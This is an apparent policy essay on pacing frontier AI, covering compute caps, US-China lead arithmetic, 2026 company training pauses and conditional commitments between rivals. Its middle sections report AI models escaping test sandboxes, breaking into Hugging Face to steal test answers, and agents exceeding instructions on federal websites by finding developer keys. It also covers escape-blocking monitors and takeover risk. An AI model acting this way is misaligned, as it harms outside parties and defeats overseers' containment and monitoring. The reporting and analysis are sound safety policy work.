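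Alexander argues that safety rules like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would barely affect the ratio. These bills require large developers to publish safety policies and test their models for dangerous capabilities. Alexander estimates that this adds about 1% to the cost of training a model, and might add 2% after the next round of demands. At 2%, a tenfold advantage would shrink to about 9.8-fold, a loss of three to six days by the formula above.

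None of those rules is a compute cap, and a cap could slow the US far more. By the same formula, a cap that halved US compute would set the country back 3.6 to 7.2 months, which could be the entire measured lead. Alexander accepts that strict enough rules could slow American AI substantially. The threat from China would then be a relevant objection, especially once China has solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s.

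Chip exports affect the balance much more than safety rules do. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or illegally. If Washington approved exports of Nvidia's B30A chip, it would gain less than 4 times as much. Rhodium projects that strict controls would double the US advantage in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. The United States could then halve its own compute and still have a 6:1 advantage. That advantage might not last, since rapid growth in Chinese chip production would reduce the ratio to 5:1 by 2030 even without a cap.

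These calculations assume that a cap lowers the country's total compute, but a per-firm cap may not. In the first section's example, a cap of 250,000 H100-equivalents per firm frees 300,000 in country A. If A's smallest developer takes 50,000 of these and a new firm takes the other 250,000, A still has 1 million H100-equivalents, now split equally among four firms, but its largest project is half as large as before.

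Whether A has lost ground depends on what it needs the compute for. Four firms can serve as many customers as three, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that much of the value of a compute advantage comes from using AI across the economy. But training the most capable model takes a lot of compute in one project, and country B's largest developer now has 300,000, more than any firm in A. A's four firms will also repeat some of each other's experiments.

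The real United States would start from a stronger position than country A. Under a cap of 1 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would each still have nearly as much compute as all of China, if the earlier count of 1.12 million chips is right.

China could respond by combining its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that pools computing power much like an electrical grid. If the United States divided its compute among more firms while China combined its own, China's largest project could catch up with America's long before the national totals were equal. Training a single model across distant data centres is difficult, though, so the network may be more useful for running models than for training the largest ones.

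A cap set at a fixed number of chips would also become a greater disadvantage each year. If total US compute stayed at seven times China's present level and China's compute doubled annually, China would catch up in about 2.8 years.

### How quickly China would catch up

Say that the leader is L months ahead, measured in months of progress at the frontier's normal pace. The leader slows to a fraction r of that pace, and the rival advances at a fraction v. The gap shrinks by v − r each month, so the two are level after

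L / (v − r) months

provided v is larger than r. If it isn't, the rival never catches up. The last column of the table shows how much later the leader reaches the level at which its rival draws even, compared with going at full speed.

| Lead (L) | Leader's speed (r) | Rival's speed (v) | Months until level | Delay gained, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 32 | 16 |
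| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | Never | No limit |

If the rival keeps its full pace, the delay equals the lead, however gently or sharply the leader slows down, so a country that is 8 months ahead can delay by at most 8 months. If the rival slows too, the same lead allows a longer delay. Halving compute doesn't necessarily halve progress, so the speed r is not the same as the share of compute that remains under a cap.

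People who make the ceding-ground argument usually assume that v is 1. That fits 2023 to 2025, when Chinese models stayed roughly seven months behind a frontier moving at full speed. More recently, v may have been higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. By that measure, the open models, the best of which are Chinese, are improving about 1.4 times as fast. At that rate, they would close their 4.4-month lag in about 11 months, even without any caps. However, the trend lines that scaling01 fitted to Epoch AI's index show no such convergence.

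Either way, those speeds come from a period when Chinese developers could copy leading American models as they improved. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found that American models' outputs were being used in increasingly sophisticated ways to train Chinese ones. Nobody knows how much of China's progress this explains. Following is also easier than leading because the leader has already shown which directions work.

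The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that the United States was 4 to 8 months ahead in raw capability, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. China would then be making 4 to 8 months of progress in 12 months, or averaging a third to two-thirds of the current pace. The group reasons that China would slow down because it would have to discover for itself much of what it now copies.

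The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year is a judgement, but scaling01 reached a similar figure by extrapolating trends. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and on the overall Chinese trend a Chinese model would match it 11 months later. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai put the wait nearer nine months. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 by early November, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview. The wait may therefore have been only seven months, although Raschka and scaling01 use different indexes. This suggests that the AI Futures Project's estimate is somewhat too long, but Moonshot could learn from newer American models during those seven months, which it could not do in a halt.

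For a slowdown short of a halt, suppose that v falls steadily from 1 when the United States goes at full speed to L/12 when it stops. The formula then gives

12 / (1 − r) months

whatever the size of the lead. At half speed China catches up in two years, and at three-quarters speed in four. The delay gained is 12 months in both cases, so the United States can choose how to spread out its extra year but can't make it longer. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's own conclusion that pacing by the United States alone buys a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could buy several years and perhaps decades.

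China's speed also depends on its supply of chips. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's speed would fall by half, and an American developer at half speed would keep its lead indefinitely. But a longer wait could produce a bigger improvement. Leakage from American companies to China would also raise v.

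### Slowing only the United States

The most detailed proposal for slowing American AI without waiting for China is the AI Futures Project's plan, which limits how companies use their compute rather than how much they hold. It could start with a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. Companies would then have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for published safety research.

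Each minimum has an obvious loophole. A company could get an outside customer to generate training data for it, so the plan has companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. A company could also label ordinary research as safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell the two apart, so the plan relies on companies publishing their safety research. If a company used its safety compute to improve its models, it would pay for the work alone and its competitors would share the results. The group would start this minimum at about 5%, work out which details companies may keep secret, and then raise it. Auditors with the same access as employees would check how each company used its compute.

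The group suggests two alternatives. One would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most if AI was greatly speeding up research, and hardly at all if it wasn't. The other would limit the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors. The group prefers this in principle, because fixed shares of compute provide most of their extra time early on, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research. But it would take longer to prepare, and a government could more easily use it to punish a company it disliked.

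The group has several answers to the objection that this would let China win. China might choose to slow down as well, since it also wants to avoid disasters. If it doesn't, the United States can use up part of its lead and speed up again when China gets close. Slower American progress also gives Chinese developers weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to steal.

A country's lead depends heavily on whether its rival can steal its models. American companies can't yet keep out the hackers of a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could have it almost as soon as they do. If the companies slow down and spend the time on security, the United States might have a larger lead when superhuman AI arrives, even if its lead is smaller until then.

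This is a good argument against assuming that v stays at 1, but parts of the plan weaken it. Requiring companies to spend 70% of their compute on customers makes American models cheaper and easier to use, and therefore easier to distil. Chinese developers can also use published safety research, which the group assumes would advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5% of compute on improving models. Whether China slows down as much as the group expects will depend on how well companies can stop customers from copying their models.

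Speeding up again in time could also be difficult. A government that thinks it is 8 months ahead would expect a rival at full pace to take 16 months to catch up while it runs at half speed. If it is only 4 months ahead, the rival would catch up in 8. Current estimates of the lead differ by more than 4 months. Speeding up would be easier under the AI Futures Project's plan, which lets companies go back to training as soon as the rule ends, than under a cap on chips held. After a cap on chips, companies would first have to buy or rent the missing chips, perhaps from the rival that had bought them.

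### Whether falling behind is worse than the risk

To illustrate what a year might be worth, the AI Futures Project supposes that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a well-run system of risk limits could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead. With three frontier companies, the group says, each could be allowed to create a risk of roughly 1% a month. The combined risk would reach 42% over 18 months, which is how long the group assumes the most dangerous period would last at full speed. If pacing stretched that period to 30 months, each company's monthly limit would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total the same.

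The payoffs from the previous section (10 for winning alone, 2 for losing and 0 for a disaster) give a rough test of the fourth premise. Suppose that racing is certain to preserve the lead, and that a China that overtakes the United States runs the full 75% risk of disaster. Racing is then worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Pacing is worth 6 if the lead survives and 0.5 if it doesn't, so pacing is better unless it has more than a 64% chance of losing the lead. If the risk of disaster is instead 10% at full speed and 5% with pacing, that threshold drops to about 6%. The more likely someone thinks disaster is, the greater the chance of losing the lead they can accept in exchange for pacing.

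Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because a China that got ahead could dominate them militarily. Responding to him in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop. But he argues that a better model doesn't become military power until someone has built the drones, found the minerals and energy, and trained the engineers, and that China may be stronger in those areas whoever has the better model. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judge that the rich democracies dominate chips, cloud computing and applications, while China leads in energy and dominates critical raw materials and connected devices. They rate the two sides about equal in AI models.

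Bauschard argues that a lead matters if it changes what one country can do to another, for example by letting it attack computer systems the other can't defend. By that standard, the hacking scores are more relevant than the general indexes, and in July 2026 they favoured the United States by a wide margin. Bauschard also warns against too large a lead. If Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

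Those doubts carry less weight if AI comes to do most AI research. Suppose that full automation makes research five times as fast, and that the leader achieves it six months before its rival. By the time the rival does the same, the leader has made progress that would once have taken 30 months. If a cap had cut the lead to two months, the leader would have made only 10 months' worth. Something like this may have begun already. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind, closer than earlier Chinese models had come, but added that "the months are denser now".

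Rhodium describes disagreement over how decisive that speed-up would be. Anthropic and many supporters of tight chip controls think it could be enormous. Others, including Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, see automated research as another step in the normal development of AI. Experiments might still need a great deal of compute, in which case a country with several times as many chips could automate research second and still overtake the leader. A rival that stole the leader's model could also avoid most of the delay.

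If the speed-up is as large as Anthropic expects, a lead is most valuable when AI is also most dangerous. The AI Futures Project would have the United States slow down most at that stage, accepting that the country might have to speed up again if China came close. According to Rhodium, Anthropic would slow China too, by tightening controls on chips and rented compute enough that the United States could limit itself without losing its lead.

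## What happened when AI companies limited themselves

The best American AI companies are usually only a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone has a smaller lead to lose than the United States does. OpenAI and Anthropic still held back some of their own work in 2026 without waiting for a rival to agree. They paused or delayed training and moved staff to safety work, but neither adopted a compute cap or announced anything that required it to give up chips. Even so, 2026 provides the best evidence so far on whether restraint at one company leads to restraint at others.

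### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That day, 867 people had signed by name and 267 anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The total had passed 1,200 by the next day, when *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) named some of the senior signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

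The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Their main worry was AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

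OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But OpenAI expected the world to need pacing "at some point" in the future, once AI was speeding up development enough, according to the endorsement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

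The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as their reason for requesting international tools. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow things down alone. Without outside verification, a company that tries can't prove that it has slowed. As in a prisoner's dilemma, the signatories would welcome a reciprocal limit but would not expect their employers to accept a unilateral one. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, added that companies and governments must prepare such tools before they need them, or they will coordinate by worse means or not at all.

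Anthropic had taken much the same position in June, when it called for a coordinated slowdown among frontier developers. It did not pause on its own, and four days after the call it released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web said topped every major benchmark.

If competitive pressure ruled out all unilateral restraint, neither company should have slowed down that summer. Both did.

### Pauses after accidents

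In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both events as signs of growing risk.

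Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It put its largest planned training run on hold for longer and ran smaller ones in the meantime. It also began monitoring its riskiest work more closely, which adds about 20% to the compute that this work needs, so the same chips can do about a sixth less of it. The extra compute will be needed for as long as the monitoring lasts, whereas the pause in reinforcement learning lasted only two weeks.

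Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, but on 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during hacking tests. Most of the training had resumed by the time it told the public. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, who had to meet set security goals before they could return.

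Some people in the industry credited the letter with these pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a success story for the letter. The timing makes this doubtful. In Axios' report on the letter, Altman already attributes a pause in OpenAI's training to the Hugging Face breach. Since Anthropic kept quiet about its own pause until most of it was over, that pause can't have encouraged anyone else.

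A company whose AI agents have just attacked somebody has good reason to stop and fix the problem whatever its rivals do, because a second accident would lose it customers and bring stricter rules. This makes the situation closer to a harmony game than to a prisoner's dilemma, so companies don't need an agreement to restrain themselves in this way. For the same reason, these pauses are weak evidence of what a company will do when the danger falls mostly on other people, or when nothing has gone wrong yet.

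### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in mid-September 2026, Amodei argued for going further. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He had thought slowing down in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

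His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and look at how it trains models as well as at the finished product.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support, since antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down.
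3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei would keep export controls on chips in the meantime.

Anthropic took only the first step unilaterally. In the essay, it committed to embedded evaluators, and it had begun working with some by the end of November. The evaluators make it easier to trust any later promise to slow down, but this commitment doesn't limit how fast Anthropic can develop AI.

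Dave Karpf doubts that the evaluators would be much of a check. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Amodei's precedent, the supervisors who sit inside banks, works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Pay is also a problem, because an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will sooner or later apply to join them. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn the same as the company's staff, the money probably comes from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, whose accounts were fraudulent.

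The one piece of evidence on how an invited evaluator behaves is a November report by the nonprofit METR. After examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding was uncomfortable for a company calling for a slowdown, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may have liked it. A harder test will come when an evaluator wants to publish something that would delay a release or drive away customers.

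Karpf notes that the first responses from rivals were favourable, both from Altman and from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI through SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had already talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, though getting them all to agree might be difficult. A week before that report, the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI laws had called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

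On 25 September OpenAI again paused training, this time of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed a review of several incidents from the summer. OpenAI agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

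OpenAI later linked the September pause to another accident, in which an agent had escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep agents off the open internet. The pause was therefore probably not a reply to Amodei, whose essay had appeared less than two weeks earlier. It was another of the "ad hoc decisions to slow down" that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained about to Nolan after the summer pauses. Adler said the industry needed pacing that was predictable and that others could verify.

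### The measures of 30 November

Anthropic was the first company to delay training without an accident prompting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a framework for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic would take before any law required them. The most important is a delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November and postponed it by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment before it began.

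| Measure | What Anthropic gives up | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | At least six weeks on its next frontier model | Continue smaller-scale research and development |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model, for its first 14 days, to improve later models | Use its older models for the same research |
| Staff moves | More than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance capabilities | Keep the rest of those teams at work |
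| Hold on releases | General release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse | Go on selling its existing models |

None of these is a compute cap. During the delay, Anthropic keeps all its chips and can use them for smaller experiments, so some of the research continues. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points to a footnote in which Amodei expects the smaller-scale work to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

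Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, the delay could use up almost half of that lead. But six weeks is short compared with the time Amodei wants for safety research. It is about a ninth of a year, and in September he was hoping for a year or two. The delay is also small compared with the speed-up in AI development. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it was a year ago and loses six whole weeks of the coming year, it will still make nearly 1.8 times the earlier year's progress.

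People outside Anthropic can't tell how much the delay slows the company down. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is some protection, but the employee would have to know that the delay was fake, which is hard if the next run could plausibly have started in either month. The staff moves are better evidence of sacrifice. Amodei took people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and he had already moved dozens from the same teams indefinitely in recent months.

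Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because shares move for many reasons and the company had been public for only 11 days. But it gives no support to the idea that any slowdown makes a company's shares fall.

### Fourteen days or ninety

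The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, and Amodei explains his reasoning for it more explicitly than for the other measures. He sees self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to make their chips run more efficiently or to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. A waiting period puts a gap between generations, which gives human researchers some time with a new model before it helps build the next one. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei concedes that 14 days is short but argues that it is enough to stop "the tightest version" of the self-improvement loop.

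He proposes that legislation require a much longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend substantially. The wait would apply to frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones. The law would also block companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until their safety and security had improved to match. These proposals limit how companies use models and what they may build, but not how much compute a company holds.

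Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing the ability to stop its AI. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. Six waits at Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add up to 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months.

Häggström's figure of 84 days overstates the delay in Anthropic's favour, as he recognises, because it assumes that research stops during each wait, when in fact it continues with the previous model. Suppose that each new model lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would take about 9.3 days with the new one, so each wait delays them by only about 4.7 days, and all six waits by 28. If each model made research five times as fast, a 14-day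 wait would delay them by just over 11 days. The rule therefore delays research most when self-improvement is fastest, which is a point in its favour, but even then the delay cannot exceed two weeks a generation.

### OpenAI's proposal on the same day

Later on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

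One suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that companies can calculate before they release a model. But companies would have to agree on a common set of texts and on how to compare models that break text into different units. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure what a model can do with tools and time to think.

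Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. They argue that shared rules are necessary so that careful companies do not fall behind. They cite their own September pause, which they say came "at a real competitive cost", but they give no figure.

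Both companies called for restraint on the same day, but neither accepted the other's version of it. According to Reece, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman focus on how much smarter than people it should become. A developer that waits 90 days between generations can still reach any level of capability eventually, while one that faces only a limit on capability can advance towards it at full speed.

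### Whether anyone followed

One company's restraint counts as spreading only if a rival learns of it and then does something comparable without a sufficient reason of its own. Four acts might qualify.

| Later act | Earlier act it may have followed | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's summer training pause | OpenAI's summer training pause | Anthropic's own incidents |
| OpenAI's September training pause | Amodei's September essay | OpenAI's own incidents |
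| The Altman and Brockman essay | Amodei's essay that morning | OpenAI had floated part of the idea a week earlier |
| Anthropic's outside review by METR | OpenAI's outside review by METR | Anthropic may have wanted a review anyway |

The third row is a statement, so it would require little of OpenAI even if it were a reply. The week before, Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a shared measure and published OpenAI's scores. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as echoing Amodei's concerns, but the essay contained no new delay to match Anthropic's.

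The outside review is the most convincing case of one company copying the other. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and Anthropic then arranged for METR to review Anthropic's own incidents. The two companies also built similar monitoring systems. OpenAI's system alerts staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and calls in a human.

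The other large American developers did less in public. Senior employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed the July letter, and Musk welcomed the September plan, but the reports by Nolan, Axios and Lotz mention no training pause at any of the three companies. Rojas notes that Google, like OpenAI, has kept up frequent model updates. Amodei does not name a rival that has matched his commitment to embedded evaluators. He points instead to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages similar steps across the industry.

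It is too early to judge the November delay by this standard. Rivals heard about it on 30 November, and rearranging a training schedule in response would take more than a few days. If one of them postpones a large run in the next few months without having had an accident of its own, that will be much stronger evidence than anything from the summer.

### The race to the top

Amodei expects others to follow because of what he calls the race to the top. He means that a company can show that a responsible practice is workable, and that competition for staff, customers and good publicity will then push others to adopt it. His main example is hiring. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of them have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in it.

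This is Amodei's account of his own company, and he doesn't name the practices or the rivals. It is still plausible, and the spread of outside reviews and monitoring is consistent with it. Nolan saw something similar in September, when OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while taking care not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

That second half is the problem for pacing. A rival that ignores a published safety method saves only the cost of using it, while one that ignores a six-week delay gains up to six weeks on the company that delayed. The pressures Amodei describes would have to outweigh that gain, and they are probably weakest when the sacrifice is largest. A recruit may well prefer the company that monitors its agents, but a customer who wants the most capable model has a reason to prefer the company that didn't wait.

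Amodei also admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this undermines the strategy, because Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence at the same time as it induces them to improve their safety. He considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the trade is a bad one. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still exert some of this influence from second place. If Anthropic mainly wanted to raise standards, it could therefore give up more of its lead than it has.

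Karpf objects to companies setting the pace at all. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but believes that commercial ambition comes first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also thinks Amodei favours only rules that would help Anthropic, such as making rivals adopt the tests it already uses. The November proposals partly answer this. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be several times longer than the one Anthropic observes now, so it would slow Anthropic too. But it would bind competitors equally, and if everyone slows down, the leading company may well stay in the lead. The proposals also do not refute Karpf's general point that a voluntary limit lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it.

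Häggström considers the unequal waits the main fault. Amodei thinks the right wait is 60 days or more but will not adopt it alone. Häggström replies that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do. He supports SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), a proposal for a company to stop and publicly explain why. Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

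Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the case against stopping alone with hypothetical numbers. In his example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, while dropping out gives 60% if nobody follows.

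The conclusion depends mostly on that proviso. Suppose a stop by Anthropic might set off a general slowdown, which would raise the odds of a good outcome to 90%. Stopping is then the better choice if the chance that others follow is above one in three. If, as Mowshowitz objects, Anthropic's presence at the front makes everyone hurry, and this takes five percentage points off the odds whoever wins, staying in the race gives only a 65% chance of a good outcome, and the threshold falls to one in six.

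Nothing in 2026 suggests that a rival would have followed so readily, but no company stopped completely. The pauses were short, most followed accidents, and Anthropic disclosed one only when it was nearly over. A frontier developer that stopped completely and publicly explained why would put far more pressure on governments and rivals than a six-week delay does, but it would also leave those rivals much more of the market to take.

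## Conditional commitments between rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training in 2026 without asking their rivals for anything in return. In a conditional commitment, a company offers to limit itself if its rivals accept a comparable limit. That should ease the fear of falling behind, but only if the rivals believe the promise and one company is willing to go first.

Suppose two developers each use 400,000 H100-equivalents, and one of them would accept a limit of 200,000 if the other did. It could make the offer in four ways.

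| Form | What the developer promises | If the rival does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| I will if you will | To go down to 200,000 once the rival has | It stays at 400,000 |
| Matching in proportion | To cut by the same percentage as the rival | It stays at 400,000 |
| Acting first | To go down to 300,000 now, and back up after six months unless the rival has followed | It loses a quarter of its compute for six months |
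| A limit with a right to drop it | To stay at 200,000, but with the right to leave if the rival goes higher | It stays at 200,000 until it decides to leave |

The first form is the safest for the company that offers it, but two companies that both offer it can wait for each other forever. Matching lets them move in small steps, though they have to agree on what counts as a match. In the first section's example, country A uses 1 million H100-equivalents and country B 600,000. If both cut by 15%, A gives up 150,000 and B gives up 90,000, and the ratio of A's compute to B's stays at 1.7. If B had to match A's cut chip for chip, the ratio would rise to 1.9.

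The last two forms differ in what happens by default. If a developer adopts a cap first and no rival joins it, the cap lapses automatically. A developer with a right to drop its cap has to announce that it is leaving, and the awkwardness of doing so may keep it in for a while. Some naval treaties between the world wars had exit clauses of this kind.

### Making the promise credible

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) points out that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, while a threat does so when it fails. In a conditional commitment, rival A promises to cap itself if rival B does, and threatens to keep racing if B doesn't. If B thinks A will race anyway, B has no reason to cap. If B thinks A is frightened enough of AI to cap alone, B can wait for A to do so. In the game of chicken, for example, A's best reply to a rival that races is to cap, so A's threat to keep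 racing is a bluff.

A developer that says it will slow down if others do has promised very little, because it can always say that the others haven't slowed down enough. A more convincing promise would have an observable condition, a stated limit, a deadline and a financial penalty. For example, the developer could promise to use no more than 250,000 H100-equivalents from 1 July, provided that auditors report by 1 June that its rival is under the same limit, and to forfeit a $5 billion deposit if it breaks its word.

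With a deadline, B knows when the offer runs out and A knows when it is free to carry on. To deter cheating, the deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If cheating is worth $2 billion and auditors catch half of all cheats, a deposit above $4 billion is enough. If they catch only a quarter, the deposit has to be above $8 billion, so the $5 billion deposit is too small.

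The observable condition is probably the hardest part of a conditional commitment to get right. Outside estimates of Meta's compute, for example, are too imprecise for a rival to base a promise on.

### Who goes first

Suppose there are three developers, A, B and C. A caps itself unconditionally, B will cap itself once one other developer has, and C will once two others have. A's cap meets B's condition, and A's and B's caps together meet C's, so all three adopt caps even though only A was willing to do so alone.

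If A also decides to wait for one other developer, no one adopts a cap. A waits for B, B waits for A, and C waits for both, although all three would accept caps for everyone.

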